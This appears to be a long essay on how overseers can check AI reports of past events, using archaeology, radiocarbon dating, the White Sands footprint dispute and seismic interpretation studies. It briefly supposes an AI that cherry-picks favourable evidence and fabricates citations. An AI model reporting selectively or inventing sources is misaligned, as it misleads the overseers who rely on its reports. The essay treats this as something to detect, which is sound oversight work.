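The easiest fault to find is a source that does not exist. Kansa reports that the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded a client who found fabricated citations in a report, and that similar citations appeared in a $1.6 million report for the government of Newfoundland. Kansa fears that archaeology will fill up with citations to "phantom site reports", accounts of excavations that never took place. The two consulting cases show that professionals can miss fabricated citations, but not how often this happens.

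Kansa attributes the problem to language models' reliance on statistical patterns, which keep only part of the record of where each statement came from. A model can therefore produce a plausible reference to a document that doesn't exist. In a deliberately skeptical essay, Kansa doubts that developers can remove this fault without a fundamental breakthrough. Whether or not they can, the overseer can expose many invented sources by searching a library catalog or an excavation archive.

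A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because the overseer has to read it. Human scholars make this mistake too, and Gale accuses Knapp of it. Knapp quoted a 1986 paper's description of metal objects from the eastern Mediterranean as "notoriously difficult to classify" because of mixing. Gale points out that the paper was mainly about lead from a medieval shipwreck, and that its next sentence refers to the large amounts of scrap that had accumulated "by this rather late period of history". The real quotation was therefore of little relevance to Bronze Age copper. An overseer should read the sentences around a quotation and check which objects and dates they concern.

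The source may also misreport the trace. In 1873 Heinrich Schliemann announced that he had discovered King Priam's treasure at Troy, and described cutting it out of the ground while the workmen were at lunch. Chapman and Wylie note that the hoard came from several places and that the story was a fabrication. An AI could cite Schliemann's account accurately and still be wrong about the find. For an important trace, the overseer needs the excavation record or the original measurement, though forged finds raise further problems.

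Kansa suggests making this work easier by using a language model to find evidence rather than to write answers. A student who searches the archaeological database Open Context for "daily life in ancient Egypt" may find nothing, although it holds tens of thousands of records of plant remains from Egypt. A language model could turn the student's question into searches that find those records. The student could then interpret the records directly, without having to trust the model's account of them.

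### When AI output looks like evidence

AI systems also make images and three-dimensional models that a reader could mistake for records of surviving objects. IberianVoxel, for example, completes broken pots from ancient Iberia. Archaeologists rated its reconstructions between "Good" and "Very Good", but a pot can look right to experts even if the missing piece had a different shape. If the AI adds a handle and a later report counts it as a feature of the pot, the report is treating a guess as evidence.

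Philosophers of science disagree about whether an AI reconstruction can count as new evidence. For example, a system might learn from scans of many pots and accurately restore test pots whose original shape is known. It might then restore a newly excavated pot whose missing part would show where it was made. On a skeptical view, the restored shape is only a hypothesis, because the system has merely worked out consequences of the data it already had. Skeptics have said the same about climate simulations.

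The philosopher Wendy Parker has proposed a middle position on simulations, in which their results can be "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist could likewise learn from a good reconstruction that the scanned pots support a particular shape, even if the archaeologist had never seen the scans or could not interpret them.

Some philosophers go further and argue that generative AI can produce "synthetic evidence", which is new in a stronger sense. Climate modelers build known equations into their simulations, but nobody has equations for the style of Iberian pottery, so the AI has to find the patterns itself. If a pattern exists only once someone or something picks it out, the AI has added something that was not in the scans. The argument depends on this view of patterns, because if the patterns were already in the pots, the AI has only revealed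 what the existing evidence supported.

For an overseer, the system's test record matters more than which view is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system draws a handle on 90% of test pots that had one and on 30% of those that didn't. If it draws a handle on a new pot that resembles the test pots, the Bayes factor in favor of a real handle is 0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3. Without such tests, the overseer has no good basis for a number. Either way, the overseer should label the handle as a reconstruction and list the pots the system learned from as the underlying traces.

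### Sound parts and a wrong conclusion

A report can pass every check in the procedure and its conclusion can still be false. Toulmin stressed that in most arguments the data and the backing do not guarantee the claim. For example, in 1995 Budd and colleagues inferred that the ingots contained recycled copper from all over the Mediterranean, because many ingots seemed to match no known source and Bronze Age smiths were known to recycle metal. Both premises were reasonable, but researchers had few analyses of ore from the Apliki area at the time, and further sampling there turned up ore that matched the later ingots.

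Checking each citation would not have exposed that mistake, because the matching ore was missing from the evidence. An AI report can go wrong in the same way by leaving out a contrary trace or a better explanation, even if every trace it mentions is genuine.

The procedure can also miss an assumption that the AI and the overseer share. Chapman and Wylie warn that cross-checking may not correct such assumptions, and that archaeologists have often noticed theirs only after outsiders, including feminist and Indigenous critics, challenged them. An AI that learned from the same scholarship as the overseer may have the same blind spots, so the overseer should show the list of assumptions to someone likely to dispute them.

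## Counting lines of evidence and testing their independence

An AI report that cites ten traces for its conclusion isn't always better supported than one that cites two. If all ten depend on the same background assumption and that assumption is false, they can all mislead the overseer in the same direction. To judge how well the traces support the conclusion, the overseer has to find out what they have in common.

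### Why agreement is persuasive

In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell described what he called the consilience of inductions, in which a theory that explains one class of facts turns out to explain a quite different class as well. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravity, which explained the motions of the Moon and planets and also a slow wobble of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Whewell thought that no accident could produce such a match and that no false theory had ever achieved one. He overstated the second point, since physicists have replaced Newton's law with Einstein's theory, though the two give almost the same results for most of the solar system.

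When several methods agree, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Suppose two methods of dating a ruin are both broken, and each picks a century at random from the last 10,000 years. They will pick the same century only once in 100 tries, and three broken methods will all agree only once in 10,000. When the methods agree, it is more likely that they work. But this reasoning requires their faults to be unrelated, because methods broken in the same way may agree every time.

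*Legacy Data, Radiocarbon Dating and Robustness Reasoning* (Wylie, 2016) uses the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of microscopes. Optical, acoustic and electron microscopes rely on different physics, so if all of them show the same structure, it is implausible that unrelated faults happened to produce the same picture.

Disagreement between different kinds of evidence can also expose an error. In the early 1970s the archaeologist William Rathje began sorting household garbage in Tucson, Arizona. Chapman and Wylie (2015) recount in *Material Evidence* that the garbage often contrasted starkly with the consumption people reported in surveys. A second survey might have repeated the first one's error, because people would have had the same reasons to misreport.

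### Two forms of independence

Wylie distinguishes vertical from horizontal independence. Vertical independence holds between a claim and the evidence for it, so an overseer can check it within a single line of evidence. It requires that the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim not depend on the claim itself. Suppose an archaeologist argues that invaders arrived in 1200 BC because a new style of pot appears then, but dated the style by assuming that invaders brought it in 1200 BC. The pots then add no support for the date, however many are found.

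Horizontal independence holds between separate lines of evidence, and Wylie divides it into two requirements. The traces must come from the same past event but survive through separate processes, so that one accident could not distort them all. The interpretations of those traces must also not share an assumption. Wylie cites philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's study of Dead Sea Scrolls research, where this independence failed. Scholars' interpretations of the texts and of the physical remains had come to depend on each other, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

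### How a physical clock came to depend on other methods

Radiocarbon dating shows how hard it is to establish independence, even for a method that rests on nuclear physics. Plants take in carbon while they live, and a tiny share of it is radioactive carbon-14. After a plant dies, its carbon-14 decays at a steady rate. The chemist Willard Libby realized that anyone who knew the starting proportion could measure what remained and calculate the time since death:

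Age = half-life × log₂(starting proportion ÷ remaining proportion)

The half-life is the time in which half of the carbon-14 decays, about 5,730 years. A sample with a quarter of its original carbon-14 is therefore two half-lives old, or 11,460 years.

Before radiocarbon, archaeologists dated most sites by the order of their layers and by changing styles of pots and tools, which they tied to written records where they could. Many expected Libby's method to replace all this, because temperature, pressure and chemistry don't affect the decay rate. But the calculation also needs the starting proportion, and that turned out to vary. By Wylie's account, the causes include:

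- fossil fuels, which have added carbon without carbon-14 to the air
- nuclear tests, which added extra carbon-14
- the Sun, whose activity changes how much carbon-14 forms in the upper atmosphere
- the sea, where organisms take up carbon in different proportions from those on land

To correct for this variation, researchers measured the carbon-14 in wood they had already dated by counting its annual rings. They used the results to draw a calibration curve, which converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years. They also calibrated with historical records, sequences of artifacts and the order of layers, the kinds of evidence that radiocarbon was supposed to make unnecessary.

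Sunspot activity affects both the carbon-14 in the air and the climate, and the climate affects when and how fast trees grow. Tree rings are therefore a less independent check on radiocarbon dating than they seemed, even though nothing that distorts a tree's growth changes the rate of radioactive decay. In 2001, researchers reported different levels of carbon-14 in trees from Anatolia and southern Germany that had grown at the same time. They suggested that a weak Sun had raised carbon-14 levels and cooled the climate, which affected the two groups of trees differently because they grew in different seasons.

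Wylie concludes from this history that researchers must justify each correction with separate knowledge, such as how oceans store carbon, and not by pointing out that it makes the dates agree. Otherwise they have produced the agreement themselves.

Even calibrated radiocarbon dates need to be checked against other archaeological evidence. At the Childers site in the Ohio Valley, the dates seemed to show that people lived there for 600 years and came back later for another 200. The artifacts and the layout suggested a single stay of 10 to 50 years. In 1992 the archaeologist Michael Shott rejected a third of the samples because of contamination or uncertain origin. He then worked out what dates a short stay would produce, given the measurement errors and the irregular shape of the calibration curve. Samples of the same true age could yield dates spread over 200 years, so the best dates were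 consistent with one short stay. Shott treated neither line of evidence as beyond question, which is another of Wylie's conditions.

### What a shared assumption costs

A simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can weaken a set of evidence. Suppose that each of three lines of evidence has an 80% chance of a positive result if a claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each has a Bayes factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the lines are independent, the overseer can multiply the factors:

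4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Starting from even odds, three positive results raise the probability of the claim to about 98%.

Now suppose that the three lines share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, all three results are positive whether or not the claim is true. The chance of three positive results is then:

If the claim is true: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³ = 0.6096  
If the claim is false: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.2064  
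Joint Bayes factor: 0.6096 ÷ 0.2064 = 2.95

From even odds, the three lines raise the probability of the claim to only about 75%. One line alone would have a Bayes factor of 0.84 ÷ 0.36 = 2.33 and raise it to 70%, so the other two add about five percentage points. Most of the loss comes from the lines sharing an assumption. If each line had its own assumption with a separate 20% chance of being false, the joint factor would be 2.33³, or about 12.7, and the probability would be about 93%.

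In this example, adding positive results beyond the second weakens the case. Two positive results have a joint factor of 3.07, three have 2.95, and five have 2.31, slightly less than one result alone. Even if the claim is true and the assumption holds, five imperfect lines of evidence will all come out positive only a third of the time, so complete agreement is a sign that the assumption may have failed. Two positive results and one negative result have a factor of 4, higher than three positives, because the negative result shows that the assumption held.

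Testing the shared assumption is often more useful than collecting more evidence that depends on it. If a test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the factor for three positive results would rise from 2.95 to about 18.7, and the probability of the claim would rise to about 95%. The same arithmetic applies to AI models that learned from the same texts and to safety studies that share a flawed test.

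### The White Sands footprints

Researchers looked for shared errors in the dispute over footprints at White Sands National Park in New Mexico. *Evidence of humans in North America during the Last Glacial Maximum* (Bennett, Bustos and colleagues, 2021) reported 61 human footprints beside a vanished lake. Archaeologists had long held that the first Americans were the Clovis people of about 13,000 years ago, though some accepted sites from about 16,500 years ago or earlier. The footprints seemed far older, because 11 samples of seeds found among them, from a water plant called ditch grass, gave calibrated ages from 22,860 ± 320 to 21,130 ± 250 years. Ice sheets probably blocked the routes from Asia at that time, so people must have arrived even earlier.

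Footprints can't move from one layer to another, as stone tools can. But the 11 dates were a single line of evidence, since all the seeds came from one kind of plant in one lake. Water plants can take in dissolved carbon so old that it has lost its carbon-14 (the hard-water effect). If half of a plant's carbon is that old, the plant will appear to be 5,730 years old on the day it dies, and dating more seeds would not reveal the error.

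Bennett and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that any effect was small:

- Plants growing in shallow water at the edge of the lake were unlikely to take up much old carbon.
- The seed dates followed the order of the layers, which a large and variable effect would have disturbed.
- Material from land and water elsewhere in the basin had given matching ages for the period from about 44,000 to 25,000 years ago.

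The argument from the order of the layers is weaker than it looks, because a constant error, or one that shrank steadily toward the top, would leave the order unchanged. The comparison of land and water material is better evidence, but it stops about 2,000 years before the footprints.

The critics then tested the plant itself. *A critical assessment of claims that human footprints in the Lake Otero basin date to the ice age* (Oviatt, Madsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that ditch grass collected from a nearby spring in 1947 gave a radiocarbon age of about 7,400 years. This showed that the effect could be very large in that area, but not that it was large in the ancient lake, where the water may have been different. According to Desert Research Institute's *Footprints Claimed as Evidence of Ice Age Humans in North America*, the critics also said that the matter could be settled by radiocarbon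 dates from land plants, which take their carbon from the air, and luminescence dates from quartz.

#### Pollen and quartz

Many of the original researchers carried out both tests. In *Independent age estimates resolve the controversy of ancient human footprints* (2023), Pigati, Springer and colleagues dated conifer pollen from the same layers as the seeds. They also dated buried grains of quartz using optically stimulated luminescence, which measures how long ago sunlight last reached the grains. Natural radiation slowly builds up a signal in the grains, and sunlight resets it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reported in *Study confirms age of oldest fossil human footprints in North America* that the quartz was at least about 21,500 years old, and called it "highly unlikely" that three separate lines of evidence were all wrong.

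These dates shared far fewer possible sources of error with the seed dates than dates from another batch of seeds would have. Conifer pollen is not subject to the hard-water effect, though dating it relies on the same calibration curve and some of the same laboratory methods. Luminescence dating doesn't use carbon at all. Pigati told Scientific American that the new results were "statistically indistinguishable from the seed ages", but the pollen dates had uncertainties of more than 2,000 years. They could therefore count against an error of 7,000 years in the seed dates, though they would not have revealed one of 1,000 years.

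Critics replied that the pollen and quartz had their own faults. Water might have washed older pollen into the layers. Sunlight might not have fully reset the quartz, and the researchers might have overestimated how much water the sediment had held. Either problem would make the quartz seem too old. The critics also objected to where the quartz samples lay relative to the footprints. Pigati, Springer and colleagues (2024) reject all these objections in *The Geochronology of White Sands Locality 2 is Resolved*.

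Nearly all of these faults would make the footprints seem older than they are, but they generally have different causes, though some might share one. A stream that cut into older lake beds, for example, could both carry away old pollen and bury quartz before sunlight had fully reset it. The dates are therefore more independent than the critics' list of similar errors suggests, but not fully independent.

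#### Mud and the newest dates

*The Pleistocene footprints are younger than we thought* (Rachal, Dello-Russo and Cuba, 2024) estimated the hard-water effect from ditch grass now growing in a nearby creek and concluded that the seed dates were much too old. *Characterizing the American Upper Paleolithic* (2025) still reported that the dates might be 3,000 to 7,000 years too old, but noted that even 16,000-year-old footprints would be among the oldest evidence of people in the Americas.

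Holliday, Windingstad and colleagues (2025), in *Paleolake geochronology supports Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) age for human tracks*, added 26 dates on mud from lake and wetland deposits that they traced into the footprint layers. Two laboratories that had not worked on the original study did the dating. According to Live Science's *Evidence is building that people were in the Americas 23,000 years ago*, the mud dates placed the footprints between 22,400 and 20,700 years ago. Holliday counted 55 radiocarbon dates on three materials and said it would be "serendipity in the extreme" if they were all wrong.

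The new laboratories made a shared measurement error less likely but could not rule out a shared source of old carbon. Michael Waters, an archaeologist at Texas A&M University, told Live Science that the origin of the carbon in the mud was unclear and that it might have the same problem as the seeds. If so, the mud and the seeds could agree because both contain old carbon. Holliday also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the new study was not entirely separate from it.

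The newest results, from October 2026, show that the critics were partly right. Springer, Pigati and colleagues (2026), in *Humans experienced abrupt environmental changes at White Sands during the Last Glacial Maximum*, reduced the uncertainty of the pollen dates fivefold. They isolated up to 75,000 pollen grains per sample and measured laboratory contamination with pollen more than 110,000 years old, which should contain no carbon-14 of its own. The new pollen dates were consistently younger than the seed dates from the same levels, by as much as 1,330 radiocarbon years. A difference of that size would require about 15% of the plants' carbon to be old, while a difference of 7,000 years would require almost 60%.

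| Material and year of study | Age in years | How the date could be too old |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds, 2021 | 22,860 ± 320 to 21,130 ± 250 | Plants took in old carbon from the water |
| Pollen, 2023 | Similar to the seeds, with uncertainties above 2,000 | Water washed in older pollen |
| Quartz, 2023 | At least about 21,500 | Sunlight did not fully reset the grains |
| Mud, 2025 | 22,400 to 20,700 | The mud contained old carbon |
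| Seeds, 2026, before correction | 24,870 ± 340 to 21,580 ± 330 | Plants took in old carbon from the water |
| Pollen, 2026 | 23,440 ± 430 to 22,710 ± 330 | Water washed in older pollen |

Springer and colleagues used the pollen to correct the seed dates and put the footprints, now known from 20 levels, between 23,500 and 21,700 years ago. All three new pollen dates come from the lower part of the deposit, so the conclusion that the hard-water effect became negligible higher up depends more on the sediments, which show that the lake had retreated.

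They also compared four models of the ages with a climate record from Greenland ice, because the two regions' climates changed together at the time. The model with a varying correction fit best, with a correlation of 0.40. Under Wylie's rule about corrections, this fit cannot count again as fully independent support for the model, because it helped to select it. Choosing the best of four models also makes a lucky match more likely, so the reported 3% chance of one could be as high as 12%. The comparison is more useful as evidence against a large error in the ages, because White Sands dried abruptly at about the time of a sudden warming in Greenland, and the ice shows no comparable event for several thousand years on either side.

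The combined evidence makes it likely that the footprints are more than 20,000 years old. If they were only 16,000 years old, the pollen and quartz dates would both have to be thousands of years too old. But the case is weaker than almost 70 radiocarbon dates would suggest, because most of them come from seeds and mud that could share an error. The excavators found no artifacts in the loose sediment they sieved, so stone tool styles can't provide another check.

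### When more variety confirms less

The White Sands dispute seems to support a general rule that varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that this rule has exceptions.

A simple version of their model compares two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two instruments. A reliable instrument always gives the right answer, and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose that each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. The Bayes factors are:

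One instrument, used twice: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25  
Two instruments, used once each: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² ÷ (0.8 × 0.2)² = 5.06

The single instrument provides stronger support because an unreliable one would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. In this version of the model, one instrument provides stronger support whenever a true claim has less than a 50% chance of producing a positive result on a single test.

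The philosopher François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. Suppose that an unreliable instrument always repeats its first answer. Using it a second time then adds nothing, and the Bayes factor for one instrument falls to 0.36 ÷ 0.16 = 2.25. Two instruments still have a factor of 5.06, so they again give more support than one. But Claveau also found that when sources are only partly independent, more independence still does not always mean more support.

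The right model depends on the likely error. Repeating a measurement helps expose random faults, such as a counting error in the laboratory. It does little to expose a bias like the hard-water effect, which makes every seed seem older than it is, so the pollen was more useful than another batch of seeds would have been.

### Questions to ask about an AI's list of evidence

The following questions adapt these lessons to AI reports, on which they have yet to face a proper test.

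1. **Where did each item originally come from?** The 2023 paper on White Sands, the USGS announcement and the Scientific American story all describe the same measurements. An AI that cites all three has cited one study. The overseer should trace each item to the original measurement and merge the duplicates.

2. **What would make each item misleading?** The overseer can list the possible faults beside each item, as in the table above, and look for any that appear more than once. Items that share a serious fault should count as little more than one.

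3. **How large an error could the agreement hide?** Two dates with uncertainties of 2,000 years can agree even if one is wrong by 1,000. The overseer should ask for the error ranges and compare them with the size of the disputed error.

4. **Did anyone adjust one item to fit another?** If so, the overseer should ask what justified the adjustment apart from the improved fit. It also helps to remove an item or change an assumption and see whether the conclusion survives. Archaeologists do the same when they rerun a dating model with one part changed.

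5. **How did the AI choose these items?** Suppose an AI examines 20 independent lines of evidence for a false claim, each with a 20% chance of a misleading positive result. It has about a 79% chance of finding at least three positives. If it reports only three of them, the overseer will see what looks like a Bayes factor of 64. The overseer should therefore ask how many items the AI examined and what the others showed, and compare the answer with the AI's search records where they exist. Without such records, someone else can search for the same kinds of evidence and see how many unfavorable results the AI left out.

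## Testing a narrative against its rivals

Several independent lines of evidence can support a rival explanation just as well as they support the original claim. Volcanoes explained the iridium in rocks from the end of the Cretaceous almost as well as an asteroid did, so a geologist who had never thought of volcanoes would have overrated the iridium as evidence for an asteroid. An overseer therefore needs to ask what else could have produced the same evidence. An AI's report may not help with this if it presents only one explanation.

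### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin gave the classic advice on this problem in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). He compared investigators to parents who are too fond of an only child. People who have thought of an explanation notice the facts that fit it and overlook the ones that don't. They gradually stretch the theory and the facts to fit each other. Calling the theory tentative is little protection, because its author can be "lovingly tentative" about it and still look only for support.

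Chamberlin's remedy was to develop every reasonable hypothesis at once, so that the investigator has no favorite. Each hypothesis also suggests its own tests, which lead the investigator to evidence they would otherwise have missed.

The method also helps when an event had more than one cause. Geologists disagreed about what had made the basins of the Great Lakes. Some pointed to river valleys that existed before the ice age, some to glaciers digging into the ground, and others to the Earth's crust sagging. Chamberlin thought that all three groups had good evidence and that none of the causes was enough alone. Geologists therefore needed to ask how much each cause had contributed, and one who stopped after finding evidence for a single cause would never have done so.

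Chamberlin admitted that the method makes writing harder, because words can express only one line of thought at a time. Students also preferred to hear that glaciers had scooped out the lakes rather than weigh three causes. AI reports have the same difficulty. It is unclear whether a language model can grow attached to an explanation as a person does, but it generates each word based on the words before it, so an explanation in the first sentence can shape everything after it.

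### One image, many histories

Geologists have measured how people interpret ambiguous evidence. To map buried rock, they send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes. The resulting seismic image shows layers and breaks unclearly, so someone has to interpret them. Oil companies use these interpretations to decide where to drill, and engineers use them to assess sites for storing nuclear waste.

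Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, made a seismic image from a computer model of layered rock, so they knew the right answer. Synthetic images are a good source of test questions for the same reason. In the model, the crust first stretched and the rock slipped along a fault. Compression later pushed the rock back the other way, a history geologists call inversion. In 2005 and 2006, 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities each drew one interpretation of the image.

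Only 21% of the drawings showed the correct answer, which was both stretching and compression. The most common answer, at 26%, was compression alone. Another 32% of the drawings were too unclear to classify, and about 31% of the clear ones were correct. Other histories could also have produced a similar image, so some participants reasoned soundly and still gave the wrong answer.

Students and people with more than 15 years of experience failed at the same rate, 76%. Some participants seemed to see whatever they had studied. Two veterans, one an expert on compression and the other on stretching, marked the same features as faults, and each drew the type they specialized in. The model had no faults there. The totals show a weaker bias than such examples suggest. Among experts on compression faults, 29% chose compression faults, against 27% of everyone else. The gap was larger for experts on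 stretching, at 10% against 3%, but not all of these differences were statistically significant.

Sixty-two percent of participants also marked a feature in a part of the image that contained almost no data. Many of them labeled it as escaping gas or as salt or mud pushing upward, but it was a small branch of a fault. In a commercial survey, this mistake could matter a great deal, because gas can be a sign of oil.

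People also tend to keep their first idea. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data*, asked 161 students to mark the faults in a real image from northwestern Australia. Once students had decided which way the faults sloped, they seemed to fit everything else to that decision, even when the layers they drew cut across the layers in the image. The researchers found no sign that the students had reconsidered, but had only the finished drawings from which to infer the order of the work. There was a limit to what the students would accept, since only one drew the combination of slope and movement that clashed most plainly with the image.

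### Writing out how the rocks changed

A seismic interpretation implies a history of how the rock moved, and that history may be impossible. A geologist can test the interpretation by undoing the movement on each fault, on paper or on a computer, and seeing whether the layers return to an unbroken stack. If they overlap or leave large gaps, the interpretation is probably wrong.

*What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?* (Bond, Lunn and colleagues, 2012) studied the answers of 184 experts and found that just over a third were right. Only 18 had checked, unprompted, whether their interpretation was geometrically possible and could have developed over time, and they were almost three times as likely to be right as the others.

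Bond, Johnson and Ellis report in *Structural model creation* that 17 of the 18 experts were right. They also describe these experts as more than 40 times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds. A rise from one in three to 17 in 18 increases the odds 34-fold, from 1 to 2 up to 17 to 1, but it nearly triples the probability of being right, which gives a better idea of the benefit.

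The comparison doesn't show that checking caused the success, because better geologists may be more likely to check. *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation* (Macrae, Bond and colleagues, 2016) reported a randomized trial that addressed this problem. The trial used a real image from the North Sea, for which nobody knows the right answer. Five leading experts interpreted the image separately, and each listed six to nine key features of their interpretation. Participants' scores depended on how many of an expert's key features they also found.

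The researchers first surveyed 444 experienced geoscientists, who found an average of 2.83 features. Those who wrote about the timing of geological events tended to score higher, even after the researchers allowed for experience and other techniques. Those who wrote a long general justification of their interpretation did not score significantly higher. Only five people described how the whole structure had evolved, too few for a useful comparison.

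For the trial, the researchers recruited another 49 geoscientists from four oil and gas companies. Managers who did not know the hypothesis randomly divided them into two groups of roughly equal experience. The control group of 24 had to interpret the whole image. The test group of 25 had the same task but was also told to focus on how the structure had evolved and to summarize that history in writing.

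The test group found an average of 4.12 features, 62% more than the control group's 2.54. If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 trials. The test group had less experience, with a median of 14 years against 20.5, and finished sooner.

The trial shows that the instructions helped, but not exactly how. Only 14 of the 25 people in the test group described the history. They averaged 4.71 features, against 3.36 for the 11 who explained their drawings in some other way, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. In the control group, 83% said they had considered the history, yet only one of them had left any evidence of it. Macrae and colleagues conclude that writing the history down is what improves an interpretation. An overseer should likewise ask an AI to show the sequence of events, because its assurance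 that it considered the sequence deserves little weight.

The trial's main limitation is that it scored participants on agreement with five experts, not on truth. The experts' interpretations all differed, so at least four were wrong in some respect. All five also thought the image showed a body of salt. If they were mistaken, participants who made the same mistake could have gained points.

The 2012 study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because its researchers knew the right answer but did not assign people to groups at random. Both studies support writing out the history, and because their weaknesses differ, they make a stronger case together than either does alone. However, they share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. Each also used only one image.

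A smaller experiment suggests that the form of the evidence matters too. Bond and colleagues gave 19 geologists data from 11 boreholes through the same model rock instead of the seismic image, and 69% recognized the inversion. The researchers suggest that having to connect one borehole to the next made people question their interpretation as they drew it. But the borehole data also identified the faults and rock layers, which may have made the task easier, and most participants whose backgrounds were known worked in mining, where such complicated structures are more common.

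### Just-so stories and useful ones

Scientists often dismiss an untested account of the past as a "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features. The best-known attack on such accounts in biology is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, by the evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979). They complained that their colleagues explained almost every trait as an adaptation produced by natural selection, and that when one explanation failed, these biologists replaced it with another of the same kind. Gould and Lewontin also criticized them for accepting explanations simply because they were consistent with natural selection, although "plausible stories can always be told".

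In one of their examples, from 1976, the biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away. He did this three times at each nest, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their mates at first, but were much less aggressive in the later trials. Barash's explanation was that a male has more reason to fear a rival before the eggs are laid, when the rival could still father the chicks.

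Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognized the dummy from earlier trials. Barash's explanation and this one both predict that aggression will fall, so the fall has a Bayes factor close to 1 and does little to decide between them. A better test would show a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs are laid. He should stay fairly calm if Barash is right, but attack if males learn to ignore a dummy they have seen before.

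Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds in 1978 and did not find the behavior Barash described. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarce among eastern bluebirds, so a male that attacked his partner would risk being left without a mate. This could be true, but if researchers explain every unexpected result in this way, no result can count against the theory.

Currie and Sterelny, in *In defence of story-telling*, accept that some historical accounts deserve the label "just-so", but argue that stories are essential to historical science. They mainly answer the skeptics by arguing that a coherent story is harder to produce than it seems. For example, an eruption in 1883 wiped out the plants and animals on the volcanic island of Krakatoa, and life later returned. In a coherent account of that return, plant-eaters can't arrive before plants. Each species must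 also have lived in the region, had a way to reach the island, and been able to survive the conditions there when it arrived. As scientists learn more about the circumstances, fewer stories remain possible.

Putting events in order can also expose a contradiction between parts of an explanation that look reasonable separately. Some mathematical models explain human cooperation partly by the punishment of freeloaders. For this to work, punishment would have to appear early in human evolution. But the models also assume that punishers can signal to each other and coordinate, and Currie and Sterelny argue that these abilities probably evolved only after people were already cooperating.

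They also distinguish productive speculation, which leads researchers to new evidence, from idle speculation. The writer Nancy Marie Brown has proposed that Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic ivory carver of the early thirteenth century, made the walrus-ivory chess pieces found on the Scottish island of Lewis. Nobody has direct evidence of this, but the idea gives researchers a reason to compare the chemistry and style of the pieces with those of other ivory that might be Margret's work. An interpretation of what a Stone Age figurine meant to its maker may be just as plausible, but it is idle if nobody can think of a way to test it.

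The seismic trial supports both sides. People's interpretations improved when they had to give a history, as Currie and Sterelny's argument suggests they would. But the five experts produced five different interpretations, all consistent with the image and with accepted geological rules. Coherence narrowed the possibilities but left more than one, which supports Gould and Lewontin's demand for tests that can distinguish between plausible stories.

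### The family under the stairs

A story can seem convincing for a long time before anyone can test it. When Vesuvius buried Pompeii in 79 CE, victims' bodies left hollows in the ash, which excavators later filled with plaster. Four of the casts come from under a staircase in the House of the Golden Bracelet. One shows an adult who wore the bracelet and held a small child. People long assumed that the adult was the child's mother and the group was a family.

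Pilli, Vai and colleagues (2024) tested DNA from bones in the plaster for *Ancient DNA challenges prevailing interpretations of the Pompeii plaster casts*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the four people were probably all male, and none of them were related. Dutchen reports in *Ancient DNA Challenges Stories Told About Pompeii Victims* that the DNA also overturned a popular story about two people who died entangled in the House of the Cryptoporticus.

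The traditional account of the family had some evidence behind it, including the bracelet, the adult's hold on the child and the shared hiding place. But it relied on the assumption that an adult with jewelry and a child must be a mother. William Buckland had made a similar mistake with the "Red Lady" of Paviland. The account also predicted that the adult would be female and share half of her DNA with the child, and DNA tests contradicted both predictions.

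The DNA supports neither the old story nor a new one about strangers who comforted each other as the ash fell. It shows only that the four were not a biological family. They might have been neighbors, or a household that included servants or an adopted child. This one case can't show how often vivid accounts are wrong, but it does show that a moving, widely believed story can fail the first direct test.

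### Asking an AI for rival accounts

These cases suggest a procedure for judging an AI's account of the past. The experiments behind it tested people, so applying it to AI is an inference.

1. Before asking which account is right, ask the AI for several accounts that could explain the main traces. At least one should be of a different kind, such as a side effect, an error in the records or a combination of causes.
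2. Have the AI write out each account in stages, with the approximate date of each stage and what made the next one possible.
3. Check that each stage is physically possible and could have followed from the one before, using sources other than the AI.
4. List the traces that each account predicts, including any that nobody has looked for yet.
5. Look first for the traces on which the accounts disagree most.

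Suppose an AI reports that drought drove people out of a river town. When the overseer asks for other explanations, the AI suggests an attack or a change in the river's course.

| Account | Trace it predicts | Stage to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | Narrow tree rings on nearby hills in the years before people left | Stored food ran out before the rains returned |
| Attack | Burned houses, with tools left inside | An enemy was close enough to reach the town |
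| River moved | A dry channel beside the town, of the right age | Wells could not replace the river |

Leaving out a rival can make the evidence for an account look much stronger than it is. Say that excavators find that people took their tools with them. With invented numbers, this has an 80% chance of happening after a drought, a 10% chance after an attack and an 80% chance after the river moved. If the accounts in the comparison start out equally probable, the probability of drought is:

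Drought against attack only: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%  
Drought against both rivals: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8) = 47%

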